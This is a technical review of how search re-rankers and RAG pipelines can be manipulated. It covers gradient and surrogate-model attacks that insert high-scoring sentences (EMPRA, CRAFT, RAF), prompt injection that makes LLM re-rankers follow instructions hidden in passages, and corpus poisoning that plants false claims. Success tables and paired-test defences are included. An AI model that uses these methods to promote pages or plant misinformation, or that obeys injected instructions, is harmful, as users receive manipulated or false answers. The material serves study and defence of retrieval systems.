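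To find out where pages gain or lose citations, the researchers sent the home internet questions again and recorded the pages that ChatGPT's search returned. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Every cited page came from these search results. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of the list, 12.2% in places 6 to 10 and 3.5% in places 11 to 20.

How often and how high ChatGPT's search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations within websites, while all the page features together explained 2.8%. ChatGPT supplies one combined list after its internal re-ranking, so the 32% covers both the first search and the re-ranker, and nobody outside the company can separate the two.

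A controlled experiment on the last step changed only the order of the sources. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. So with ChatGPT, an edit that makes the re-ranker place a page higher could increase the page's citations, even if the edit has no direct effect on the answering model.

### Why more citations don't prove re-ranker bias

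Most GEO experiments keep the candidate documents fixed, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). An edited page in these tests does not have to pass an initial search or a re-ranker, so any gain comes from the answering model. This applies to both the 41% gain from quotations and the later null results.

On a live engine, an edit could take effect at any stage. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists failures unrelated to ranking, such as broken page code or a system that cuts off the text before the answer. An author who repairs the code and adds a quotation at the same time could easily, but wrongly, credit the quotation for the new citations.

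A higher re-ranker score doesn't necessarily show bias either, since some edits, such as adding the agency's reason for the four-day limit, make a passage more useful. To measure bias, researchers would have to change the page without making it more relevant. They could add the unsupported sentence about experts to one copy of the home cook's passage and a neutral sentence of the same length to another, then ask people who don't know the test's purpose to grade both for relevance. If the grades were equal but the re-ranker consistently scored the copy that mentions experts higher, that would be evidence of bias, even if no answer engine cited either copy.

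## Attacks that search for high-scoring wording

An author who edits a page by hand can try a few versions and wait to see how each one ranks. An attacker who can run a ranker can have a program try thousands of versions and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose a shop wants its page about plastic tubs to rank first for the cooked rice query, although the page contains nothing about rice. Its problem is to

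maximise s(q,d′), subject to sim(d,d′) ≥ λ, fluency(d′) ≥ φ and edits(d,d′) ≤ m

where d is the original page and d′ the edited one. The first limit keeps the two pages similar in meaning, the second keeps the new one readable, and the third caps the number of words changed or added. Without these limits, the shop could replace its whole page with the query or with high-scoring nonsense, and neither would sell any tubs. Some attacks aim for a rank instead of a score, such as a place in the top ten.

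An attacker can't try every possible version of a page. A page with 20 replaceable words and five alternatives for each has 6²⁰ versions, or nearly four quadrillion, so the attacker needs a way to guide the search. A white-box attacker can use the model's gradients, while a black-box attacker can test finished versions on the victim (the ranker under attack) or on a substitute model.

### Why another model can stand in for the victim

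A *surrogate* is a model that the attacker trains to imitate a hidden ranker. The attacker sends the ranker many queries and records the order of the results. They then train the surrogate to reproduce that order, treating each passage as more relevant than the ones below it. Because the attacker has the surrogate's parameters, they can use its gradients.

The surrogate can differ internally from the victim as long as it gives high scores to much the same wording, as rankers trained on similar data often do. Many of them favour early answers and words from the query, for example, so a sentence that raises one ranker's score will often raise another's.

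In *EMPRA*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of surrogate model matters. Their main victim was a 12-layer MiniLM cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They trained one surrogate on the victim's rankings for 6,837 queries and another on its rankings for 200. They also tried four public models trained on other data, such as Natural Questions, which required no queries to the victim. The first surrogate ranked MS MARCO passages almost as well as the victim, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.370 against 0.395. The second scored 0.230, and the public models scored between 0.166 and 0.210, about the same as BM25 (0.184).

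### From synonyms to whole sentences

*PRADA* (2022) is an early black-box attack that replaces words with synonyms. It trains a surrogate model, uses it to find the words that most affect the document's rank, and replaces them one at a time with nearby words from an embedding space. The attack adds almost no text, but it has few ways to make an off-topic page relevant, since synonyms for "tub" or "lid" have nothing to do with rice.

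EMPRA leaves the original text alone and inserts a new sentence. It starts from a sentence in the document and an *anchor*, which is the query, the top-ranked document or the most similar sentence in that document. It then moves the sentence's vector E towards the anchor's vector A in small steps:

E ← E + η · clip(∇cos(E,A), −ε, ε)

The gradient ∇cos(E,A) gives the direction that most increases the cosine similarity between E and A. The clip function limits each number in the gradient to between −ε and ε, and η sets the step size. After every step, another model turns the vector back into words. For the tub page, the result after 25 steps might be a sentence about keeping cooked rice in a tub.

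EMPRA does this for every combination of sentence and anchor, tries each result at every position in the document, and keeps the version with the highest value of

α · coherence + (1 − α) · relevance

Coherence is a BERT model's estimate of how well the new sentence follows its neighbours, and relevance is the stand-in ranker's score. Bigdeli and colleagues set α to 0.5. The attack worked about as well at any value up to 0.95 and weakened only when α reached 1, where relevance no longer affects which sentence is chosen.

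They took 1,000 MS MARCO queries and had the victim re-rank BM25's top 1,000 passages for each. They then attacked five passages ranked 51 to 100 and the five ranked last. The table gives the percentage of attacked passages that reached the top ten.

| Attack | Stand-in ranker | From places 51–100 | From places 996–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Surrogate, 6,837 queries | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4, asked to rewrite the passage | None | 65.0 | 28.7 |
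| Query copied to the start | None | 86.9 | 47.8 |
| EMPRA | Surrogate, 6,837 queries | 95.6 | 64.9 |
| EMPRA | Surrogate, 200 queries | 83.1 | 47.5 |
| EMPRA | Four public models | 74.3–85.2 | 35.1–47.6 |

Bigdeli and colleagues present EMPRA as an attack that doesn't rely on a surrogate, but their headline figure of almost 96% comes from using a surrogate trained on 6,837 of the victim's rankings. With any other surrogate, EMPRA did slightly or clearly worse than copying the query to the start of the passage, which needs no model or computation. Its advantage in those cases is that it is harder to detect, since a simple filter can find an exact copy of the query.

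A stand-in model's ranking quality also poorly predicted how useful it was for the attack. Of the four public models, the best ranker gave the lowest success rate (74.3%), and the worst gave one of the highest (84.4%).

The sentences transferred well to other models. Bigdeli and colleagues gave the texts chosen with the best surrogate to two other cross-encoders, based on ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, and 92.2% and 89.6% of the passages originally ranked 51 to 100 reached the top ten. No rankings from either model had been used for the surrogate. But both models were trained on MS MARCO, like the victim, so the result shows transfer only between models trained on the same labels.

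### Training a language model to write the sentence

EMPRA runs a new search for every document. CRAFT, the method in *Led to Mislead*, does much of the searching in advance and trains a language model on the results. It has three stages:

- *Collecting examples.* Qwen3-32B sees the query, the document to promote and the five top-ranked documents, and writes candidate sentences. MiniLM ranks the document with each sentence inserted at each position. The most successful sentences go back to Qwen for up to five rounds of improvement.
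- *Fine-tuning.* A second language model learns to write the sentences that worked best.
- *Preference training.* The second model writes several sentences for the same document. It then learns to prefer the one that got the document highest in the top ten (s⁺) to the one that came closest without reaching it (s⁻).

The loss in the last stage is

L = −log σ( β [ log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻) ] )

where π(s) is the probability that the model writes sentence s, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the model is equally likely to write either sentence and 0.41 when it is twice as likely to write the successful one. This stage matters a lot. On MS MARCO queries, it raised the share of passages from places 51 to 100 that reached the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

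CRAFT rejects sentences that contain the query or answer it directly, so the ones it keeps are harder to spot. Its "coherence" limit in practice requires at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top-ranked documents. This mainly ensures that the sentence has plenty of words for a ranker to match, and the sentence can still fit badly with the page around it.

The next table gives the percentage of passages that reached the top ten on the TREC 2019 queries, for the stronger of two CRAFT models and a rerun of EMPRA. The first number in each cell is for passages originally ranked 51 to 100, and the second is for those originally ranked in the last five of 1,000.

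| Victim | Type | EMPRA | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Cross-encoder | 78.7 / 44.2 | 79.5 / 56.9 |
| ELECTRA | Cross-encoder | 75.1 / 45.6 | 76.2 / 53.7 |
| DistilRoBERTa | Cross-encoder | 68.5 / 43.5 | 72.3 / 52.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Embedding model | 49.9 / 17.5 | 53.7 / 26.5 |
| RankZephyr | Listwise LLM | 32.1 / 15.5 | 41.1 / 23.5 |

Both attacks were less effective against the embedding model and the LLM re-ranker, which differ most from the MiniLM model that guided CRAFT. Even so, adding a sentence chosen with a small cross-encoder moved four in ten passages into the top ten of a re-ranker with 7 billion parameters. CRAFT's largest gains over EMPRA were on passages from the bottom of the list, but those passages would not reach a re-ranker that receives 100 candidates unless the new sentence also raised them in the first search.

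In the same tests, PRADA moved only 1.6% of the passages ranked 51 to 100 into MiniLM's top ten and 0.7% into RankZephyr's.

Success rates on MS MARCO queries were much lower, at 44.5% for CRAFT and 43.5% for EMPRA, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The choice of test queries probably explains much of the drop. For 125 of the 1,000 queries in the first stage, no sentence promoted a passage far enough to become a training example, and all 125 went into the 200-query test set. The figures from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

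It is also unclear how much access CRAFT needs. *Led to Mislead* describes the trained model as independent of the victim, but in its procedure a ranking model re-ranks every candidate and the top-ranked one is selected. If that model is the victim, the attacker still needs to query it for each new document. The comparison also leaves out the plain copy of the query that did so well in Bigdeli and colleagues' tests.

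### Searching with an LLM re-ranker's own gradients

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked LLM re-rankers directly in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, using a method called Rank Anything First (RAF). The re-rankers ordered lists of products, and the attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the end of one product's description. RAF needs the model's gradients, so it runs only on models whose weights are public.

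RAF chooses the added text one token at a time, with two objectives. The ranking loss is low when the model is likely to begin its ranked list with the target product's name. The readability loss is low when the model finds the new token a natural continuation of the description. RAF first uses gradients to shortlist 512 tokens, then calculates both losses exactly for each of them and combines them as

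L = 40 · L_rank + w · L_read, with w = 2(H_max − H) / H_max

H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, and H_max is the largest value it can have. If the model is certain, w is 2 and readability has its greatest influence. If every token is equally likely, w is 0 and only the ranking counts. RAF then picks a token at random, with better ones more likely, so the search doesn't get stuck on an early choice.

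Xing and colleagues tested the attack on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which ranked books, cameras and coffee machines. The target's average rank was between 2.36 and 5.33, depending on the model and type of product. They compare this with 5.5, the middle of a list of ten, but they assumed that figure instead of measuring ranks without an attack. A product could rank well above or below 5.5 on its merits.

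The test of the two objectives on Llama 3.1 8B gives a better comparison, because one version added fluent text without optimising it for rank.

| What the search optimised | Average rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and readability | 3.69 | 14.1 |
| Ranking only | 5.01 | 75.1 |
| Readability only | 5.81 | 13.1 |

Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. Surprisingly, the search found better-ranking text when it also had to keep it readable. Xing and colleagues report that, without the readability objective, the shortlist changed so much from step to step that the search had trouble converging.

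When RAF optimised text for cameras on Llama, the text achieved an average rank of 3.37 on Llama and 3.32 to 3.92 on the other three open models. On GPT-5.1, a much larger OpenAI model, the average was 5.76, slightly worse than the assumed 5.5. Xing and colleagues therefore don't claim that RAF works reliably on closed models. The open models date from 2023 and 2024, so the strong results may not apply to current LLM re-rankers either.

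They measured naturalness in three ways, none of which settles whether an ordinary reader would notice the added text:

- *Perplexity.* RAF's text scored far better than that of two rival attacks in nearly every test. But RAF's readability objective lowers almost the same quantity, so this mostly confirms that the optimisation worked.
- *A word list.* The researchers checked for words such as "top" and "recommend". RAF had no consistent advantage over either rival.
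- *Human comparison.* People saw pairs of texts from RAF and one rival and found RAF's more fluent, more persuasive and less artificial. The rival's text was often garbled, and the comparison included no ordinary product descriptions.

RAF also tended to reuse the same generic phrases for different products. Each description may look normal by itself, but the repetition would show up across a whole catalogue.

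### Who checked that the meaning stayed the same

All four attacks are supposed to keep the document's message, or at least produce text that reads naturally. EMPRA's formal problem requires the edited document to stay above a similarity threshold, but the algorithm only limits how far each sentence's vector moves and never checks the finished text against that threshold.

*Led to Mislead* argues that CRAFT preserves the core message because it leaves every original word in place. But an added sentence can make a false claim or contradict the sentence after it. The paper measures meaning with BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. For passages ranked 51 to 100, CRAFT, EMPRA and PRADA all scored 0.9. When most of the text is identical, most tokens match perfectly, so one false sentence lowers the score very little. Changing "four days" to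 "three weeks" in the home cook's passage would probably lower it even less.

Other automatic tests measure the quality of the writing. GPT-2, an older language model, gave the original MS MARCO passages a perplexity of 45.1, compared with 42.5 for CRAFT's versions, 40.0 for EMPRA's and 118.4 for PRADA's. Fluent text can still be false, so these figures aren't evidence that the meaning survived.

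Bigdeli and colleagues had two annotators read 32 documents from each attack, say whether each one seemed manipulated and rate its fluency from 1 to 5. The annotators weren't asked whether the edited documents still made the same claims. They judged EMPRA's documents free of manipulation 59% of the time, but the untouched originals only 50%, so the test hardly measured manipulation. Fluency averaged 3.42 for EMPRA, 3.59 for the originals and 3.36 for Brittle-BERT, an attack that puts a string of mostly meaningless fragments at the start of a passage. For EMPRA's documents, the two annotators agreed on fluency hardly more often than chance would predict.

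The printed examples are better evidence, and they count against the claim. One passage advises readers to tell their health care provider which supplements they take, and explains that pregnancy raises the need for certain nutrients. For a query about who can take prenatal vitamins, EMPRA moved this passage from 91st place to first by adding a sentence that says anyone can take them during pregnancy. IDEM, a rival attack in which a language model writes a linking sentence, moved it to second place with a sentence that says children can't take them. The original passage contains neither statement. PRADA replaced "minerals" with a word about metalworking.

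RAF made a similar addition in one example, where a book reached first place after the new text claimed that it had won a Pulitzer Prize. The program had no instruction to use authority cues. Its search rewards only rank and fluency, so it does not penalise false claims.

These examples don't show how often such attacks change a document's meaning. To find out, researchers could ask people to list the claims in each version without knowing which is the original, and compare the lists.

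### Text that gives the model instructions

An LLM re-ranker receives the developer's instructions and the passages in a single prompt. If a passage contains a sentence addressed to the model, the model may follow it as though the developer had written it. This is called *prompt injection*. A page about roof repairs could then rank first for the cooked rice query without mentioning rice, cooking or fridges.

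Unlike the other attacks in this section, an embedded instruction works because the model treats text in the passage as instructions. CRAFT's sentences, for example, work because the ranker treats them as evidence of relevance. An embedded instruction doesn't need to resemble an answer, and a re-ranker that judged relevance perfectly could still fail if it followed instructions in the passages it was judging. A small cross-encoder such as MiniLM has no written instructions to override.

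MonoT5 falls between the two, because fixed prompt words in its input label the query and the document. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) found that adding such words to a passage could raise its score, whatever the query.

Qian and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of embedded instruction on LLM re-rankers. One replaces the ranking task with an order to choose the attacked passage, and the other redefines what counts as relevant. They first had each model rank passages without an attack, then put the instruction in a passage that the model hadn't chosen. An attack succeeded if the model now ranked that passage first. Success rates were high for several models. Larger, more capable models were often more susceptible, possibly because they are better at following instructions, including those they should ignore. In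 a web search test, however, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model resisted the attacks better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated these experiments and extended them to more models and subjects. They tested pairwise, listwise and setwise re-rankers, but not pointwise ones.

| Question | Qian and colleagues (2025) | Yin and colleagues (2026) |
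|---|---|---|
| Are larger models more vulnerable? | Often | Confirmed as a general trend |
| Does the instruction's position matter? | Little, in limited tests | Yes, with a statistically significant effect on ranking quality |
| Does the type of model matter? | Hardly tested | Encoder-decoder models resisted strongly |
| Does the attack work on specialised subjects? | Hardly tested | Yes, including biomedical search and fact-checking |

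An encoder-decoder model reads the whole input with one network and writes its output with another, while most current LLMs use a single network for both. The study's encoder-decoder models were two versions of Flan-T5, with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters. In other model families, smaller models also tended to be less vulnerable, and Flan-T5 was trained differently, so the design may not be the only reason for its resistance.

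Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to whole rankings. They put instructions in every non-relevant candidate and used a setwise re-ranker, the type that had been easiest to manipulate. A high success rate didn't always mean a large fall in nDCG@10, which doesn't change when two irrelevant passages swap places. Average nDCG can also mislead a developer, because it may barely change when an attacker promotes one page for one query.

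## What the re-ranker does to attacks on answer-generating systems

A RAG system shows users an answer instead of a ranked list of pages. A planted page with the false claim that cooked rice keeps for three weeks therefore does harm only if the language model reads it and repeats the claim. Researchers call this kind of planting *corpus poisoning*. An attacker may not need access to the system's own files, because some systems disclose which public sources they use. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) identified such sources automatically and generated false documents to publish on them.

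Many poisoning studies put the planted text straight into the model's prompt, or test it with an initial search but no re-ranker. Adding a re-ranker changes the results a lot, though not always in the same direction.

### From a planted page to a wrong answer

Most RAG systems split documents into chunks before any query arrives. A system that cut the home cook's passage after 128 characters would leave "rice" in one chunk and "four days" in the other. A false claim could be split the same way. For the attack to work, the first search has to return the chunk with the claim. The re-ranker then reorders the candidates without removing any, and the system keeps only the top few. Finally, the language model has to use the planted chunk instead of the other chunks or its own knowledge.

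The chance of a wrong answer is therefore a product of conditional rates:

P(wrong answer) = P(C) · P(R|C) · P(T|R) · P(G|T)

C means the claim survives chunking, R means the first search returns it, T means it is in the top five after re-ranking, and G means the generator (the answering model) repeats it. The rates in this example are invented.

| Stage | Pages that survive this stage, of those that reached it | Pages left |
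|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 90% | 90% |
| First search | 80% | 72% |
| Re-ranking and cut to five | 50% | 36% |
| Repeated in the answer | 70% | 25% |

A study that put the page straight into the prompt would report 70% success for an attack that works 25% of the time.

An edit can also help at one stage and hurt at another. Suppose the attacker adds an instruction to the model that raises the generator's rate to 90%, but the extra text dilutes the page's subject and cuts the first search's rate to 50%. The attack then works 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 20% of the time, less often than before, although a test of the generator alone would show an improvement.

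### Attacks that lose ground at the re-ranker

*SilentRetrieval* (Jiachen Qian, 2026) attacks the first search. The attack takes the passage that an embedding model ranks first for a question and adjusts its wording so that it stays close to the question. A language model then adds a sentence with a false answer. For each of 3,452 questions, Qian planted one such passage in a collection of 361,000 Wikipedia passages. Llama 2 7B answered from the top five results, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

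| Search system | Planted passage in top five | In top ten | Answer endorses the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| The same, with a MiniLM re-ranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Embedding model and BM25 combined | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| The same, with a MiniLM re-ranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

The re-ranker protected the system by keeping planted passages out of the prompt. The passages that reached the prompt were as convincing as before, since dividing the last column by the first gives 75% to 77% in every row. Larger re-rankers kept out slightly more passages. With MonoT5-base, 68.4% of the planted passages reached the top ten.

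A loss of 11 percentage points is modest, probably because the planted passage is mostly a good passage with one sentence added. Tamber and Lin's cross-encoders likewise kept most relevant passages in the top five when a random sentence was added to the end.

The success rates may be overstated. When Qian left out the sentence with the false answer, GPT-4 still counted 21.3% of the answers as endorsing it, so the planted claim can't have caused every success.

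Other attacks lost far more. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that re-ranking can strongly reduce the effectiveness of earlier poisoning attacks. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, compared a system that had only a first search and a generator with one that also used chunking and a re-ranker. These are the success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the generator:

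| Attack | First search only | With chunking and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP, the researchers' own attack | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Both chunking and re-ranking differ between the two columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the fall the re-ranker caused. PoisonedRAG pairs the target question with a passage containing the false answer, the kind of text cross-encoders tend to score highly. Chunking may therefore account for much of PoisonedRAG's fall.

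The chunks were very small, at 128, 256 or 512 characters; the whole polished rice passage has 137. Nie and colleagues measured the damage by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's. For PoisonedRAG, the median ratio was 0.32 with the smallest chunks and about 0.7 with the largest. A system with chunks of several hundred words would break up fewer attacks.

### Attacks that gain from re-ranking

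*Can It Reach the Generator?* reports the opposite effect for seven attacks on product search. BM25 or an embedding model supplied ten products, and Qwen3-8B re-ranked them listwise, then read the top five and recommended three. One attack embeds a fixed instruction in the product's description. In three others (TAP and two versions of CORE), a language model repeatedly rewrites the added text based on the target system's responses. The remaining three, including RAF, use gradients to choose tokens.

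The researchers first kept the list of ten fixed and attacked the product in last place. Re-ranking raised the average success rate by 16.5 points compared with sending all ten straight to the generator. Cutting the list to five reduced that gain by 4.6 points. The cut hardly affected the embedded instruction but lowered TAP's success rate by 17 points, to 5.8 points below its rate without a re-ranker.

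All seven attacks moved products up on average, but the products started in last place and couldn't have moved down. Any re-ranker that ordered results differently from the first search would have raised some of these products without an attack.

A later test avoids most of this problem by starting from the product that Qwen itself had ranked tenth before any edit. The embedded instruction and the three attacks written by a language model raised that product to average ranks between 3.8 and 4.6. The three gradient attacks hardly moved it, with an average rank of 9.3.

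The researchers then put the edited product back in the collection and ran the whole search again. The table shows the results averaged across the two kinds of first search.

| Attack | Recommended, fixed list | Full search: among the ten retrieved | Full search: in top five after re-ranking | Full search: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning style | 49.5% | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% |
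| CORE, review style | 55.0% | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% |
| TAP | 56.8% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
| Embedded instruction | 43.5% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| Three gradient attacks, average | 1.8% | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

The reasoning version of CORE did better in the full search than on the fixed list. Its text tends to repeat the user's query, which helps in both the first search and the re-ranking.

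Success fell most for the embedded instruction. The paper attributes this to the first search, but losing 41% of the products there would by itself reduce success only from 43.5% to about 26%. The re-ranker accounts for the rest of the drop. It put 69% of these products in the top five from the fixed list, but only 35% of those that survived the full search.

The gradient attacks rarely succeeded even on the fixed list, so their success rate could hardly fall further. RAF succeeded there about 2% of the time, whereas in Xing and colleagues' own tests it gave products an average rank between about 2 and 5.

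For the other attacks, the main difficulty was reaching the top five. The generator recommends three of those five products, so choosing at random would recommend each one 60% of the time. For products that reached the top five, the actual rates ranged from 72% for the embedded instruction to 94% for TAP.

The re-ranker promoted attacked products more often when they came tenth in its input than when they came sixth, while the generator promoted them more often when they came sixth. The tests used one model in both roles and listings with only a title and description, so results could differ in a shop that also ranks by sales or customer ratings.

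### What the attacker optimised for

The starting positions partly explain why the results disagree. Qian's passages started near the top because the attack had fitted them to the embedding model, and a second model with different preferences was likely to lower some of them. The attacked products started at or near the bottom, so a similar difference in preferences would raise them.

The rest depends largely on whether the attack produces text that the re-ranker also ranks highly. CORE's readable, query-heavy text suits all three stages, although it targeted the generator. The gradient attacks also targeted the generator. The researchers optimised them on the same model that did the re-ranking, but their tokens didn't make it rank the products higher. Using the same model for generation and re-ranking is evidently not enough to make an attack on one work on the other.

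Two studies tested this more directly by adding the re-ranker's score to the attacker's objective. Qian did so with the same kind of MiniLM model that the defender used. The share of planted passages in the top ten rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, recovering about half of the drop that re-ranking had caused. The share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. The attack's computing time also rose, from 15 to 42 minutes per document. Qian tested this version of the attack only against MiniLM, not the larger re-rankers.

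Nie and colleagues instead removed parts of CRCP's objective one at a time. In their main setting, the attacker has a public re-ranker with the same design as the target's.

| Objective | Success with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92.2% |
| Without robustness to shifted chunk boundaries | 61.3% |
| Without the re-ranker's score | 55.8% |
| Without "coherence" | 43.4% |
| First search's score only | 14.2% |

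Removing the re-ranker's score lowered the attack's performance by 36 points. The paper calls this the largest drop from removing any single part, but its figures show a larger drop from removing the coherence term. That term is misnamed, since it measures how similar each word's vector is to the query's, which makes it closer to a second relevance score. An attack aimed only at the first search did about as badly as PoisonedRAG.

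The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful. In a separate test, cutting the weight on the re-ranker's score to a quarter of its normal value gave 45.3% success, which is worse than removing the score altogether, and the paper does not explain why. The finding that optimising for the re-ranker helps is more reliable than the 36-point figure.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* supports that conclusion with another attack, which makes very small changes to a misleading document so that it passes the re-ranker. The attack could still work with a single planted document. A re-ranker is therefore much better at filtering out attacks designed without it in mind than attacks designed to get past it.

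### Misleading passages that nobody planted

A re-ranker can also promote misleading text without an attacker. If the collection has a passage that gives a storage time for cooked pasta, it resembles an answer about rice very closely but contains none. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied such *distracting passages* in Wikipedia. They told a language model to answer from a single irrelevant passage, or to abstain if it contained no answer. The passage's distracting effect is

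DE = 1 − P(model abstains | query, passage)

If the model has a 10% chance of abstaining when it reads the pasta passage, DE is 0.9. The researchers call a passage with a DE above 0.8 a hard distractor. They re-ranked the top 25 results with BGE v2-m3 and gave the top five to Qwen2.5 7B.

| First search | Re-ranker | Queries with a hard distractor in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
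| BM25 | No | 37.1% | 51.2% |
| BM25 | Yes | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| BGE embedding model | No | 49.8% | 68.0% |
| BGE embedding model | Yes | 52.7% | 68.5% |

The re-ranker moved more hard distractors to the top, but it still improved the answers because it also moved up more relevant passages. The gain was large with BM25 but only half a point with the embedding model, so a developer with a good first search might get little benefit for the extra computation.

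To measure the harm from one distractor, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen a relevant passage and four weak distractors. Qwen answered between 79% and 83% of questions correctly, depending on where the relevant passage was placed. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points when it was in the middle and 7 points when it was last.

In tests on real search results, placing the highest-ranked passages where the model pays most attention worked no better than ordering them randomly. The top results contain both relevant passages and hard distractors, so a favourable position increases the influence of both.

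### When a false document changes the answer

A planted document that gives a wrong answer can do much more damage than a distractor, which gives no answer. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested the effect of planted documents with questions and pages from TREC's Health Misinformation track. In their main experiment, the model received a single document, and another model judged whether its answer agreed with the official answer. The table gives the share of answers that agreed, for 27 neutrally worded questions from 2021.

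| Model | No document | One helpful page | One harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |

One harmful but otherwise ordinary web page lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by more than 50 points, although the model could usually answer correctly by itself. The researchers also tested the generated documents that had outranked most of the helpful pages in the FSAP study. Documents that a language model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer harmed GPT-4.1's accuracy the most, and they had also been among the most successful at outranking helpful pages.

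The wording of the question also affected the answers. When given a harmful page, GPT-4.1 agreed with the official answer 50.9% of the time if the question showed that the user leaned towards that answer, and 37.7% of the time if the question was neutral. The models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other false health claims, which the researchers attribute to safety training.

The worst case is a prompt that contains only one harmful page. Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 pairs of pages that disagreed, and sets of ten text segments that MonoT5 had ranked highest from a mixture of helpful and harmful pages. They conclude that answers can stay accurate when the prompt also contains helpful evidence. The re-ranker's effect on the answer therefore depends on the whole list. Moving one false rice page into the top five is less serious if a page with the four-day limit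 stays there than if the false page pushes it out.

Accurate passages in the prompt don't always prevent a false answer. When the planted passage in *SilentRetrieval* appeared in the prompt with four others, Llama 2 7B (a small model from 2023) endorsed the false claim about three quarters of the time. The sentence added to the planted passage often presents the claim as confirmed by research. The study didn't compare this wording with a plain statement of the same claim, so the effect of the authority cue is unknown.

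Competition from genuine passages weakened the attack somewhat as the collection grew. With 100,000 passages, the attack got its passage into the top ten for 86.4% of questions and changed the answer for 59.8%. With 21 million, those rates fell to 74.2% and 41.5%, a larger drop for changed answers than for retrieval. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which covers 13 attacks, also found them less effective in expanded collections, according to Qian.

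Some planted claims also failed because Llama 2 had learned the correct answer in training. It tended to give the correct value for well-established constants, such as the speed of light, whatever the passage contained. Such cases made up about 18% of the attack's failures at this stage.

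## Defences and how to test them

Before choosing a defence, a developer needs to know which cues change a re-ranker's order and by how much. A paired test measures the effect of one cue by ranking two versions of a passage that differ only in that cue.

### A paired test with a neutral edit

Suppose the cue is the sentence "Food safety experts agree on this." For each of 200 queries, the developer picks a passage from the middle of the list and ranks three versions of it:

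- the original;
- an *expert version*, which adds a sentence like this one at the end, adapted to the passage's subject;
- a *neutral version*, which adds a sentence of the same length that gives no reason to trust the page, such as "You can also print this page."

All three versions contain the same facts about the subject. The developer puts each version in turn into the same list of 100 candidates, leaving the other 99 unchanged. If the re-ranker compares passages with one another, the developer also shuffles the list into several random orders, uses the same orders for every version and averages the ranks. Otherwise, sensitivity to input order could be mistaken for an effect of the cue, as may have happened in Fang and colleagues' test of dates.

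These are invented results, compared with the original passage:

| Version | Ranked higher | Same rank | Ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert sentence added | 96 | 64 | 40 |
| Neutral sentence added | 70 | 78 | 52 |

The expert sentence produced 56 more rises than falls, but the neutral sentence also produced 18 more rises than falls, so part of the gain comes from adding any sentence at all. A developer who tested only the expert sentence would wrongly credit the whole gain to the mention of experts.

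The developer should therefore compare the two edited versions with each other. Suppose the expert version ranks higher for 74 queries, the neutral one ranks higher for 42, and they tie for 84. If mentioning experts made no difference, either version would be equally likely to rank higher on each of the 116 untied queries. A split at least this uneven would then happen by chance only about four times in 1,000.

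That result shows a preference but not its size. The developer also needs the average number of places gained and, for a RAG system, the number of passages that moved into the top five. Repeating the test with other neutral sentences is worthwhile, since any single sentence might have its own effect.

### Judging a re-ranker by a language model's answers

Developers often compare re-rankers by how well a language model answers using their results, so the answer format can affect the comparison. For example, if the model has to reply "A" for a true claim and "B" for a false one, a tendency to choose "A" could make one re-ranker look better than another.

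In *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?*, Du (2026) checked whether this happens. The study compared BM25's order with the BGE v2-m3 re-ranker's, using four small language models to judge 3,119 claims from two fact-checking datasets. Du varied which label meant "true", whether the labels were A and B or X and Y, and which option came first. The models judged every claim under all eight combinations, with the same evidence each time.

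The suspicion came from an odd result in earlier work and mostly didn't hold up. Du could not confirm in any of the six main combinations of dataset and model that the format changed the re-ranker's measured benefit by more than 1.5 percentage points. No format demonstrably reversed which ranker was better. But in five of the six combinations, the results were too uncertain to rule out all the more complicated format effects Du tested for, so the study doesn't prove that format is harmless.

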